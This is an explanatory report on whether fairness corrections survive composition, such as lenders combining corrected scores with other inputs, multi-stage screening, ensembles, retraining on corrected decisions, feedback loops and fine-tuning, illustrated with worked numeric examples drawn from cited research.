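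Credit scoring already gives lenders this mixture of scores and inputs. In May 2026 FICO (2026) announced that a new UltraFICO Score was generally available. It combines FICO's standard credit score with data from the borrower's bank accounts, supplied through Plaid, a company that connects financial accounts. According to FICO, the credit bureau sends lenders the score with codes explaining it and some of the predictive characteristics drawn from the accounts. Lenders can also use the new score alongside traditional FICO scores, according to Digital Transactions' *FICO Teams With Plaid to Include Cash Flow Data in Credit Scoring*. FICO is not known to adjust its scores by group. If it did, many lenders would have much of what they would need to work backwards from the scores to a borrower's group.

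### What the lender would need to close the gap

The lender can measure its gap on a sample of applicants, but to correct its outputs it needs to know every applicant's group. The company's correction reduces the number of decisions the lender has to change, but the lender still needs its own correction. In the first example with W, where the lender approves 42% of group A and 18% of group B, it could bring both groups to 30% by changing the decision for 12% of each. If it had started from uncorrected recommendations, it would have had to change the decision for 22% of each group to bring both to 34%.

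Once the lender has group labels, though, the company's correction may do more harm than good. The company changed one decision in five at random, and a lender that sees only the recommendations can't tell which. Hopkins and colleagues warn more generally that a downstream organisation may be unable to reverse what happened upstream. With the barycenter correction, however, a lender that knows the groups and the maps can usually recover the original scores, because the maps keep people in order within their group.

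Could the lender use group labels only while designing its rule, and then decide without them? Let q with two subscripts be the share of applicants it approves for each combination of recommendation and W, so that q₁₀ is the share approved among people with a recommendation and W = 0. The gap, in points, is

24 × (q₁₁ − q₁₀) + 16 × (q₀₁ − q₀₀)

The lender can make this zero by ignoring W. Otherwise it has to reward W = 1 among people with a recommendation and penalise it among people without one, or the reverse. Ignoring W loses any information it carries about repayment, and treating W in opposite ways for the two groups would be hard to explain to an applicant. A lender with many inputs would have more options.

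The company, which already holds the group labels, could instead correct the lender's final decisions and send them back, but the lender could then work out some applicants' groups by comparing the two versions. In the example with W, every applicant changed from approved to rejected would be in group A, and every applicant changed from rejected to approved would be in group B. The lender would learn the group of 12% of its applicants with certainty. To prevent this, the company would have to run the lender's model itself and return only the corrected decisions.

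The two organisations could also design their stages together. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that some coordination is unavoidable for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Its constructions leave the later stages some freedom, so nobody has to fix the whole pipeline at the start. That result is for a different definition of fairness, but the example with W also suggests a need for coordination. Parity for every possible rule requires the recommendation and W, as a pair, to be independent of Z. Correcting each separately may not achieve this, because two inputs that are fair on their own can combine unfairly.

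To coordinate, organisations need to know about each other's models. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that companies increasingly use one AI system's outputs as inputs or training data for another, and that the origins of those outputs become hard to trace. A lender might not know that a score has been corrected, let alone for which groups or by which definition of fairness. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, recommend that providers of general-purpose models disclose whom they supply, and that companies deploying those models test fairness in their own setting. Testing would reveal the lender's 24-point gap but wouldn't give the lender a way to remove it without group labels.

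A fair data representation has the same weakness. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) shows that when a data owner transforms a dataset for fairness and passes it to others, the improvement in fairness can extend to new features that users derive from the transformed data, but not if "the end user imports data other than" what the owner supplied. A lender that combined a fair representation with an untransformed W could get the same 24-point gap as before. If it also had the original X, it could compare the two versions and look for signs of each person's group. Xu and Strohmer's argument about composition therefore favours a fair representation only when all the lender's inputs are transformed together, which requires somebody to hold all of those inputs and everyone's group.

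## Do several fair decisions add up to a fair system?

Combining two finished decisions can be as unfair as combining a corrected recommendation with an extra input. Suppose an employer uses two screening tests, and each passes half of group A and half of group B. In group A, the same people pass both tests. In group B, the two results are independent, so people who pass one test are no more likely than anyone else to pass the other.

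| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the first test | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Pass the second test | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Pass both | 50% | 25% | 25 points, favouring A |
| Pass at least one | 50% | 75% | 25 points, favouring B |

An employer who requires both passes favours group A, and one who accepts either pass favours group B by the same amount. When each test meets parity, these two gaps are always equal and opposite, because in every group

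(pass at least one) = (pass first) + (pass second) − (pass both)

and the pass rates for the single tests are the same in both groups. Auditing each test separately would not reveal the problem. The auditor needs both results for the same people.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the general study of this question, and one of its examples shows how successes can overlap more in one group than in another. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of passing a test. In the second group, half the people are certain to pass and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everybody takes the test twice and needs one pass, 93.75% of the first group succeed but only 87.5% of the second, because a second attempt doesn't help people who were already certain to pass.

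Output corrections produce uneven chances of this kind. In the running example, the correction keeps three quarters of group A's approvals and all of group B's, and approves a third of B's rejected applicants. Suppose everyone applies to two lenders that use the same model and correction but make their random choices separately. Then 75% of group A and 73.3% of group B get at least one loan. Combining fair decisions has broken parity here, but the gap is only 1.7 points, compared with 40 points if neither lender had corrected its decisions.

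### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork and Ilvento work mainly with individual fairness, which compares people instead of groups. It requires a measure D(u, v) of how much two people u and v differ for the task at hand, from 0 for equally suitable people to 1. A decision rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

where p_u is person u's chance of a favourable decision. Somebody has to supply D, and Dwork and Ilvento call this the main barrier to using the definition in practice. Their theorems assume that a suitable measure exists.

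A group-by-group correction can fail this test even on its own. The running example's correction fails it if D treats rejected applicants from the two groups as alike, because only those in group B can still be approved. Theorems about individually fair parts then don't apply to it directly, but Dwork and Ilvento extend most of their results to group definitions.

A student needs only one college offer, so decisions that are fair at each college can be unfair in combination. Suppose every college gives one student a 50% chance of a place and another a 1% chance, and their abilities differ by the same amount, so D is 0.49. If both apply to two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 75% and about 2%. The difference is now 73 points, although no college has treated either student unfairly. With enough applications, both chances approach 100% and the difference shrinks, but Dwork and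 Ilvento expect most students to apply to perhaps five or ten colleges.

If the existing colleges together are individually fair and give everyone at least a 50% chance of an offer, adding another fair college that gives each applicant at least a 50% chance keeps the system fair. Selective colleges and cautious lenders would not meet that condition.

A different problem arises when a person needs two successes, because the two decisions may rest on different ideas of who is similar. Dwork and Ilvento imagine ten equally qualified students whom a university has admitted. Two can pay the fees, five need help with a quarter of the fees and three need full support. The aid office has limited money, so it offers each student a full package with the same probability p. The admissions and aid offices have both treated the ten identically, but two students can certainly attend and the other eight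 can attend only with probability p. Whether this is unfair depends on which differences should matter for attending university. If only academic ability should matter, the system is unfair for any p below 1.

### Two tasks competing for one person

Decisions can interfere with each other even when they serve unrelated purposes. Suppose a web page has room for one advertisement. A retailer of household goods bids for a given visitor with probability p, an employer bids with probability p′, and the retailer wins whenever both bid. The visitor sees the job advertisement with probability

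(1 − p) × p′

Suppose two visitors are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each with probability 80%. The retailer bids for the first with probability 60% and for the second with probability 10%, which is fair by its own standard because the first is much likelier to buy. The first visitor then has a 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% chance of seeing the job advertisement, and the second has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance. D is 0 for this job, so individual fairness allows no difference between their chances.

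Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the tie-breaking rule does not guarantee fairness in general. Under any such rule, any two tasks with non-trivial similarity measures have some pair of individually fair decision rules that is unfair when combined. A similarity measure is trivial if it rates every pair of people as either identical or completely different.

The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, so the researchers also ran a small simulation. In it, 100 students could be invited to either a free pizza lunch or a seminar held at the same time, and each student's suitability for the two events was drawn independently. When pizza took precedence, about 20% of pairs of students had chances of a seminar invitation that differed by more than the difference in their suitability allowed. When a coin toss settled ties, both events were unfair, pizza for 20.5% of pairs and the seminar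 for 14.0%. The students were invented, but the results suggest that failures don't require specially chosen numbers.

If retailers bid more for women's attention than for men's, fewer women see job advertisements, even when the employer bids equally for both sexes. The employer could bid more for women in general, which might restore parity between the sexes. But retailers could still outbid it for new mothers, so the additional advertisements would go to other women. An employer without data on who is a parent, perhaps because the law forbids collecting it, would see no gap between men and women and would not detect the one affecting new mothers. Any correction that equalises only the groups it has labels for can miss gaps within those groups.

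Dwork and Ilvento offer a simple remedy called RandomizeThenClassify. The platform picks a task at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and then runs only that task's decision rule. If the two tasks are equally likely, both visitors in the example have a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement. The procedure preserves both individual fairness and the group definitions, and neither advertiser has to change its model or coordinate with the other. In the simulation, however, it cut the value of the invitations, measured by the suitability of the students invited, by about half. Raising everyone's chances by 10% to compensate reduced the loss to about 40%.

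The same idea works for the two screening tests. If the employer picks one test at random for each applicant and goes by that result alone, 50% of each group pass, but the employer ignores half of its information.

### Choosing from a limited pool

When places or funds are limited, one person's success reduces another's chances. Dwork and Ilvento describe a bank whose software happens to sort loan applications by surname. If the money for loans runs out, an applicant named Adams has a better chance than one named Zhang, even if the bank assesses each application fairly.

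Shuffling the applicants solves this for individual fairness. In the procedure, called PermuteThenClassify, the bank puts applicants in random order, applies an individually fair rule to each in turn and stops when the places are full. If the number of applicants left equals the number of places left, it accepts them all. Group parity may still fail. In an example with one place and three applicants, one group is a single person with a 75% chance of passing, and the other is two people with chances of 100% and 50%. Both groups average 75%, but their members' average chances of getting the place are 31% and 34%.

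A quota can make individual fairness impossible. Suppose a college has ten places and must give at least half to group A, which has five applicants. Group B has 25 applicants with the same spread of ability. Everyone in A gets a place, which leaves five places for B, whose applicants have an average chance of 20%. Some equally able people therefore have chances that differ by at least 80 percentage points.

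### Screening in stages

Hiring usually happens in stages, and only people who pass one stage reach the next. *Fair Pipelines* gives a multiplication rule for combining stages, which assumes that the first stage is fair among people who are qualified for the job itself. That assumption is demanding, because an employer who sorts CVs is more likely to check fairness among people with good CVs. Suppose everyone with a good CV gets an interview and nobody else does. If 90% of qualified candidates in group A have a good CV but only 50% in group B do, perhaps because fewer of them had advice on writing one, the same percentages reach the interview, and even a perfectly fair interview cannot close that gap.

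The outcome of a later stage can also depend on who else passed the earlier ones. Dwork and colleagues describe a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Two similar people could have very different chances of promotion if one joins a stronger team. They show that in such pipelines the unfairness can be arbitrarily large after just two stages, and that a naive audit may not detect it.

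Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, treat the whole pipeline as one problem. They leave the tests unchanged and adjust only who moves on, so their method is an output correction applied to several stages at once. For each group and stage, it sets the chance of promotion after a pass and after a fail. The aim is equal opportunity, meaning that qualified people in every group are equally likely to reach the final interview. If a single test passes every qualified member of group A but only 80% of those in group B, the policy that interviews the fewest unqualified people promotes 80% of the people in A who pass and everyone in B who passes.

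Blum and colleagues find that requiring equal opportunity after every stage, rather than only at the end, doesn't lower the share of interviewees who are qualified, although fewer qualified people may get through. Requiring equalized odds after every stage can do much more harm. In their example, the first test passes three quarters of A's qualified applicants and none of the unqualified, but passes half of B's applicants whether they are qualified or not. The second test does the same with the groups swapped. If a firm applies only the first test to A and only the second to B, three quarters of the qualified people in each group, and none of the unqualified, reach the interview. But if error rates had to match after every stage, the firm would have to ignore both tests, because each one distinguishes qualified from unqualified applicants in only one group.

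The model assumes that a person's chance of passing each test depends only on their group and on whether they are qualified. It therefore doesn't cover tests that tend to pass the same people for other reasons, as might happen if two tests both reward a confident manner. If the firm can't use each applicant's group, the best fair policy can be much worse, and in some cases that policy has to bypass every test.

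*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) finds, using hiring data, that a later stage can undo a correction if it judges candidates by similar criteria to the earlier one. The paper studies shortlists with equal numbers of men and women when most applicants are men. This differs from demographic parity, which would equalise shortlisting rates. Filling half the list with women means accepting women with lower screening scores. A manager who judges candidates by similar criteria will then tend to prefer the men, even if she has no bias against women. In their model, half of those hired are women if the manager's judgments are unrelated to the algorithm's scores. If the two agree perfectly, the balanced shortlist has no effect on who gets hired.

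They tested this with simulations on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms. Balanced shortlists brought limited gains when the algorithm's assessments closely matched the manager's. A different algorithm, which selected competitive candidates whom the manager would probably overlook, increased the share of women hired with little loss of quality. Group cut-offs for demographic parity should have the same weakness wherever one group's cut-off is lower, because a later decision-maker whose ranking is similar to the original scores will tend to reject the people whom the lower cut-off let in.

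A firm that tries to learn a fair policy from its own records knows how well people perform only if it hired them. A model can therefore meet a fairness condition on those records and still be quite unfair to future applicants, as *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) points out.

### Combining models in an ensemble

An ensemble merges the predictions of several models into one decision. Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, collected 168 ensembles from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. One assessed credit risk by averaging the predicted probabilities of nine models, and had a gap of 20.3 points between the sexes. Removing two of the nine models, both fair on their own, reduced the gap to 14.8 points.

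The two screening tests help explain how an ensemble of fair models can be less fair than its members. If the employer averages the results, scoring a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, both groups have a mean of ½. But 50% of group A and only 25% of group B score above ¾. Averaging keeps the groups' means equal but not their distributions, and approval rates depend on the distributions. Gohar and colleagues conclude that developers can build fairer ensembles by choosing suitable members and settings, without a separate fairness correction. They would have to test the combinations, though, since picking the fairest individual models may not work.

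### Unfair parts can make a fair whole

In the pipeline with two tests, each stage filters only one group, which looks unfair in isolation, but the combined result satisfies equalized odds. Dwork and Ilvento give an example for individuals. A school holds football trials before orchestra auditions, and anyone who makes the team cannot join the orchestra. Two students are equally musical, but one has a 50% chance of making the team and the other doesn't play football. If each has a 40% chance of being accepted when they audition, their overall chances of joining the orchestra are 20% and 40%.

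The orchestra can compensate by considering the second student only half the time, which gives both students a 20% chance. Someone who audited the orchestra alone would see that it accepts one student twice as often as an equally good one, and would wrongly conclude that it is unfair. The method requires knowing each person's chance of reaching the audition, and it makes the students' chances equal by lowering one's without raising the other's.

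### Correcting several outputs together

None of these failures depends on how the parts became fair. The two screening tests could have equal pass rates because someone corrected their outputs, constrained their training or transformed their data. Dwork and Ilvento use only each person's chance of a favourable decision in their proofs, and conclude that "there is no guarantee of fairness under composition" for either individual or group definitions. The same problem can therefore affect any method that makes each decision fair separately, not only post-processing.

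As with the recommendation and W, the solution for demographic parity is to make the outputs jointly independent of Z. They will be if every decision uses only the same representation, and that representation is independent of Z. Joining two separately built representations, however, can reintroduce dependence on Z.

A correction can also adjust several outputs together. In *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a college that predicts how likely each applicant is to accept an offer and to complete the degree. Each prediction has the same distribution in both groups, but when the college requires a score above 0.45 for acceptance and above 0.6 for completion, it admits people from only one group. Their correction treats each person's predictions as a single point and moves the points so that both groups have the same joint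 distribution, a barycenter (a kind of average) of the groups' original distributions.

This takes more work than correcting one score, because points with several coordinates have no simple ranking and the rank formula no longer applies. Li and colleagues therefore approximate the barycenter and use a statistical smoothing method to extend the correction to people outside the sample.

On the two screening tests, a joint correction could work as follows. In group A, it changes one of the two results for a quarter of the people, half of whom had passed both tests and half neither. In group B, it also changes one result for a quarter of the people, all of whom had passed exactly one test, so that half of them now pass both and half pass neither. The outcome is the same in each group:

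| | Group A before | Group B before | Both groups after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Pass only the first | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Pass only the second | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Pass neither | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |

Half of each group still passes each test. Now 37.5% of each group pass both tests and 62.5% pass at least one, so the employer can use either rule without creating a gap between the groups. However, fitting this correction requires someone to have both test results and the group label for the same people.

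## Does the correction survive when others train on the outputs or fine-tune the model?

A lender that buys corrected recommendations can collect several thousand of them and train its own model to give the same answer for each applicant, so that it no longer has to pay for each recommendation. It can also obtain the scoring company's model and fine-tune it, which means retraining part of it for the lender's own purposes. Both kinds of training happen after the company has applied its correction, so parity lasts only if the training reproduces it.

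### Learning from corrected decisions

In the running example, 80% of group A and 40% of group B have X = 1. The corrected decisions approve 60% of each group. They approve three quarters of the people in A with X = 1, and everyone in B with X = 1 plus a third of the rest of B.

Suppose the lender trains a model on a large number of these decisions, and the model sees X but not the group. For each value of X, it can only learn the overall approval rate of the people who share that value:

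estimate = (A's share of them) × (A's approval rate) + (B's share of them) × (B's approval rate)

Two thirds of the people with X = 1 are in group A, so the estimate for them is ⅔ × ¾ + ⅓ × 1 = 5/6. A quarter of the people with X = 0 are in group A, so the estimate for them is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ⅓ = ¼. The average estimate is 0.72 in group A and 0.48 in group B, because a larger share of group A has X = 1.

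The averages already differ by 23 points. A lender that needs a yes or no will usually approve everyone whose estimate is above one half. Here that means approving everyone with X = 1 and rejecting everyone else, so the lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. It has rebuilt the company's uncorrected model, with its full 40-point gap, from data in which both groups have the same approval rate.

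The training worked correctly. The rebuilt rule agrees with 80% of the corrected decisions, and no other fixed rule based on X agrees with more than 60%, so a developer who picks the most accurate model will pick this one. Checking the training data for a gap beforehand would not have helped, because the data has no gap.

Giving the lender's model each person's group doesn't solve the problem either. The model then learns all four approval chances exactly: ¾ and 0 in group A, and 1 and ⅓ in group B. Its average score is 0.6 in both groups, so an auditor who compares averages would be satisfied. The decisions depend on the cut-off:

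| Cut-off on the estimate | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and ⅓ | 80% | 100% | 20 points, favouring B |
| Between ⅓ and ¾ | 80% | 40% | 40 points, favouring A |
| Between ¾ and 1 | 0% | 40% | 40 points, favouring B |

No cut-off between 0 and 1 gives parity, and the usual cut-off of one half restores the original gap. The company's correction relied on chance, which the cut-off removes by turning A's ¾ back into 1 and B's ⅓ back into 0. The same happens with any random correction that changes fewer than half of the base model's decisions among people the lender's model cannot tell apart, provided the base model had treated those people alike.

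### When the labels do carry the correction

The lender can preserve parity by randomising its own decisions. If its model includes group membership as an input and approves each applicant with the probability it estimates, instead of applying a cut-off, it approves 60% of each group. Without that input, the same procedure approves 72% of A and 48% of B, so randomising is not enough by itself.

A correction that leaves nothing to chance is easier to copy. Suppose X has three levels and the company uses a separate cut-off for each group:

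| X | Share of A | Share of B | Decision in A | Decision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 40% | Approve | Approve |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | Reject | Approve |
| Low | 20% | 40% | Reject | Reject |

The company approves 60% of each group. A model trained on both X and the group can reproduce these decisions exactly with a cut-off of 50%. A model trained on X alone estimates a 50% chance of approval for the middle level, because that level contains equal numbers of rejected A's and approved B's. If the lender approves the middle level, it approves 80% of A and 60% of B. If it rejects the middle level, it approves 60% of A and 40% of B, so the gap is 20 points either way.

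The barycenter correction behaves much like these group cut-offs. Except where people tie in rank, a person's corrected score depends only on their original score and group, so a model with the same features and the group can learn to reproduce it. A model without the group can only average the corrected scores of members of A and B who share the same features, so its scores will generally differ between the groups.

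So training on the corrected decisions passes on a group-by-group correction if the lender's model receives every input those decisions depended on and reproduces their probabilities instead of rounding them to yes or no. The lender then needs to know every applicant's group, as it did when it combined the company's recommendations with its own inputs.

Labels from a model made fair during training can be easier to copy. If that model uses only X and always gives the same answer for the same X, the lender's model can copy it exactly without using group membership, and parity carries over if the lender's applicants are similar to the original model's. Labels are also safe to train on if the inputs to the lender's model are already independent of the group, which is the aim of a fair data representation.

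A fair-looking dataset can mislead its users in other ways. In an example from *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023), a data publisher copies a real dataset but replaces everybody's sensitive attribute with a random value. The attribute is then unrelated to anything else in the copy, so a model trained on the copy passes a fairness test that uses the copied data. On real people, the model still discriminates indirectly, because it relies on a feature that the true attribute influences. Van Breugel and van der Schaar note that a publisher can generate data that avoids this only if it knows where others will use the resulting model, which it often doesn't.

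### Choosing the likeliest label

Real models also exaggerate patterns in their training labels when they always give the most likely answer. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) explains this with photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the most likely label tags every woman as a nurse, while one that samples, tagging a random two thirds as nurses, keeps the original proportion. If people post the tagged photographs online and the developer trains the next model on them, always choosing the most likely label makes the "doctor" label rarer in the training data with each round.

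Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this drift. Suppose each round adds m labels from people and k from the latest model, and a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, which doesn't grow as the dataset does. Then, however many rounds follow, the bias stays within

δ × (m + k) / m

of its original level. If models supply half of the new labels, the limit is 2δ. If they supply 80%, it is 5δ.

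The limit is useful only when δ is small. One of their experiments used a model that labels activities and the people doing them. In activities where women made up about 70% of the people in the dataset, the first model labelled 90% as women. δ was therefore about 20 percentage points, and even the limit of 2δ allowed the share labelled as women to reach 100%. After 16 rounds, that share was 95% when half of the new labels came from models and 97% when 80% did. In activities that men dominated, the share labelled as men also rose quickly.

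Results were much more stable in another experiment, which used an image dataset where half of the pictures showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.3% when models supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8% when they supplied 80%. This model also gave the most likely label each time. The researchers explain its stability with a conjecture about networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, including the noise. According to the conjecture, when such a network is uncertain, its answers across many similar pictures tend to have the same mix as the training labels, as if it were sampling.

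If the conjecture holds for loan decisions, a large network trained on corrected decisions might preserve parity better than the running example suggests. The network would need features detailed enough for it to memorise individual decisions and infer each person's group without being told it. The lender's model has a single yes-or-no feature, so it can do neither. The researchers tested the conjecture on images and text, not on fairness corrections, so a lender would still have to measure the gap between groups in its own model's decisions.

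Their limit also doesn't guarantee parity when the group is missing from the inputs, because it covers only measures of bias that can be calculated from the inputs and the label. A lender's model that samples using X alone keeps the overall approval rate at 60%, as the limit guarantees, but produces the 23-point gap between the groups.

### Training on generated data, generation after generation

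A model's outputs can also end up in its own developer's training data. Hopkins and colleagues describe a language model that other companies use to write articles, which the developer then collects from the web to train the next version. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google's researchers were worried enough about such a loop to watermark their translation system's output so that they could avoid training on it later.

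In an earlier paper, *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested how such loops affect fairness. In one set of experiments, they trained an image classifier, used it to label new generated images, trained the next classifier on those labels, and so on. Two of the datasets were pictures of digits, coloured to create two artificial groups. Over 40 generations, accuracy on these two datasets fell by 10 to 15%, and the demographic parity gap and the gap in error rates both grew. On the harder of the two, each gap grew by about 20 points.

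Because the pictures always came from the same generator, the labels alone caused the decline from one generation to the next. Wyllie and colleagues stress that such harm can arise even when the inputs do not change. Their results on photographs of faces are harder to interpret. On one face dataset, the classifier started at only 57% accuracy on a two-way choice and fell to chance within ten generations. On another, the first generator misrepresented the data so badly that the classifier was close to chance from the start.

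Decline is faster when the pictures themselves come from a chain of generators, each trained on the previous one's output. The generated pictures became useless for training after about 15 generations on the easier digits, after 5 on the harder ones, and within 5 on the faces. In one of the face datasets, the smaller group disappeared from the generated pictures. These experiments are a worst case because each model learns only from the one before it. Replacing half of the generated data with real data slowed the decline considerably.

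An auditor can miss unfairness by checking a model only against the labels it was trained on. When Wyllie and colleagues compared each classifier's answers with the labels from the previous classifier, accuracy was almost 100% and the gap in error rates was zero. The damage showed only when they compared the answers with the original data. In the running example, another company could train a model that copies the lender's cut-off decisions perfectly. Measured against those decisions, the model would make no errors in either group and would appear to satisfy equalized odds, while approving 80% of A and 40% of B.

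Wyllie and colleagues also tried a remedy. In every generation, they balanced the training examples across combinations of group and label as evenly as a limited pool of extra examples allowed. This reduced unfairness in three of the four datasets. In the fourth, which divided people by race, age and sex, the generator produced too few examples of most races for the method to help. The remedy needs a group label for every example in every generation, so it involves similar work to refitting a correction after each change of model.

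### The "fairness collapse" experiments

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin ran a test on text using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with about half a billion parameters, and 27,752 short biographies drawn equally from 28 professions. They trained the model on these human-written biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on its own writing, and repeated the cycle five times. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of real biographies. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

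Their main measure comes from a test in which the model chooses between a person's true profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, they took the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then combined these differences into a root mean square, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large differences. The table also covers general knowledge, measured by a standard multiple-choice test called MMLU, and two tests of gender stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs gives the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, and SoFA compares the probabilities the model gives to the same stereotype when it is applied to different gender identities.

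| | Start, after human text | Five rounds on its own continuations | Five rounds on its own whole biographies | Four more rounds on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between men and women (points) | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Accuracy on professions | 80.1% | 77.4% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| General knowledge | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% | 34.6% |
| Stereotypical sentence preferred | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% | Not reported |
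| SoFA bias score | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 | Not reported |

The clearest result, in the second column, is that training the model on its own continuations raised the accuracy gap by about six points, while further training on human text left it roughly unchanged. For attorneys, the model's advantage in recognising men grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points, and for nurses, its advantage in recognising women grew from 8.8 to 42.8. The model's existing associations therefore became stronger, whether they favoured men or women.

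Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does, and the early results support this. After the first round of training on continuations, the accuracy gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 points while the general knowledge score barely moved, from 42.1% to 42.0%, so a developer who tracked only general knowledge would have missed the change. They also point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept improving. This is weaker evidence because they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's own writing is easy for it to predict.

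Several measures did not end up much worse, or worsened mostly for reasons other than the generated text. With whole biographies, the accuracy gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round, then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model did about as well as guessing on general knowledge, so the recovery may reflect lost ability rather than greater fairness. With continuations, the preference for stereotypical sentences jumped to 61.3% in the first round but ended below where it started. The difference in the probability the model assigns to men's and women's biographies went from −0.093 to −0.106 in both versions. It reached −0.103 with human text alone, so most of that change did not come from generated text.

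The researchers also ran a variant in which every round of training restarted from the same earlier model, so only the generated text changed. The accuracy gap still ended at 17.9 points with continuations and 18.9 with whole biographies. This suggests that the bias is in the text itself, and that a developer can't avoid it by training a new model on an old model's writing. Whether the pattern holds for much larger models, other languages or other sensitive attributes is unknown.

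Neither group of researchers corrected a model's outputs for fairness and then followed the correction through later generations. Both tested how bias in generated data grows, so their figures don't measure how fast a post-processing correction would fade. In the running example, the correction disappears in one generation if the lender uses a cut-off, and later generations cause no further damage because their training labels no longer contain any randomness.

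### When the weights move on without the correction

Companies also pass on models themselves, as a file of the numbers, or weights, that the model learned in training. The earlier layers of a neural network turn an applicant's data x into an intermediate description, which engineers call an embedding. The last layer turns the embedding into a score. An output correction comes after that:

company's score = w · φ(x)

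corrected score = T_Z(w · φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the embedding, w stands for the weights of the last layer, and T_Z is the correction for the person's group. A lender that fine-tunes only the last layer keeps φ, throws away w and learns new weights r from its own records:

lender's score = r · φ(x)

The correction is lost because it was never part of the weights. A lender that downloads the model and uses it unchanged loses it too. The company could supply T_Z along with the weights, but a lender with a new last layer would have to refit T_Z, as after any other change of model.

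The company made its correction after training, so the correction did not change the embedding. The lender therefore gets no benefit from the correction, but also loses no information because of it. A company that wants its customers to get a fairer model might prefer to build fairness into the weights by penalising unfairness during training.

Hopkins and colleagues tested what happens downstream when a company does this. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The models had to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and the background served as the sensitive attribute. In their mix of pictures, 67% of the birds on water backgrounds were water birds, compared with 50% of those on land backgrounds. A perfect classifier would therefore have a demographic parity gap of 17 percentage points, so no model could achieve both parity and perfect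 accuracy.

The researchers trained upstream models of a standard type, ResNet18, by minimising

prediction error + α × unfairness

where α sets how heavily unfairness counts. They varied α from 0 to 25.6 and used three definitions of fairness: demographic parity, equal false positive rates and equalized odds. They then retrained the last layer of each model on separate pictures for the same task, again with a fairness penalty of varying type and strength. Altogether they trained more than 10,000 models and plotted the accuracy of the retrained ones against their remaining unfairness.

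The more heavily the upstream model was penalised for unfairness, the less accurate the best available downstream model was at a given level of unfairness. The upstream choice of fairness definition also mattered more than the downstream choice. Using the same definition at both stages brought no consistent benefit, so a downstream developer could not rely on adopting the supplier's definition to avoid the loss of accuracy.

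A likely reason is that an upstream model under a heavy penalty discards details that help identify the background, and some of those details also help identify the bird. The last layer can only reweight what is in the embedding, so it can't recover them. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it directly.

Their theorem describes how a downstream developer could undo the upstream fairness, and why that would be costly. In simplified form,

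C₁ × (ε_down / ε_up) ≤ size of r ≤ C₂ × η

where ε_up measures how strongly the upstream model's output still depends on the attribute its developer wanted it to ignore, and ε_down does the same for the fine-tuned model. The downstream developer may want its model to ignore a different attribute, and η measures how far it falls short. C₁ and C₂ depend on the models and the fairness conditions.

The theorem does not require ε_down to be as small as ε_up, so the fine-tuned model need not inherit the upstream model's fairness. But to depend on the first attribute much more than the upstream model did, it needs large weights in its last layer, and a small η keeps those weights small. A developer pursuing its own kind of fairness therefore has less room to undo the upstream model's fairness. Hopkins and colleagues describe this as a footprint that shows up only when one looks at accuracy and several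 kinds of fairness together.

The experiment is limited because the attribute was a background rather than a group of people, both stages had the same task, and retraining changed only the last layer. A company that fine-tunes the whole network can also change the embedding, which gives it more ways to recover accuracy but also to lose fairness.

### Earlier tests on language models

Several years earlier, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) examined the same question for language models with a two-stage test. One developer fine-tunes a language model while penalising bias. A second developer replaces the last layer and fine-tunes the entire model on a new task without taking any steps against bias. The tasks include detecting hate speech and toxic comments, predicting people's occupations from short biographies, and working out whom a pronoun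 refers to. The paper reports that reducing bias in the first model also made the second less biased.

Later work was more doubtful. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed and colleagues, 2022) tested whether biases in pre-trained language models carry over to models built on them. Hopkins and colleagues cite it among several studies consistent with the idea that fine-tuning can undo a fairness condition imposed upstream. They point to similar findings about unlearning, where later fine-tuning brings back something a developer had trained the model to forget. The title of *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) places the responsibility entirely on the company that does the fine-tuning.

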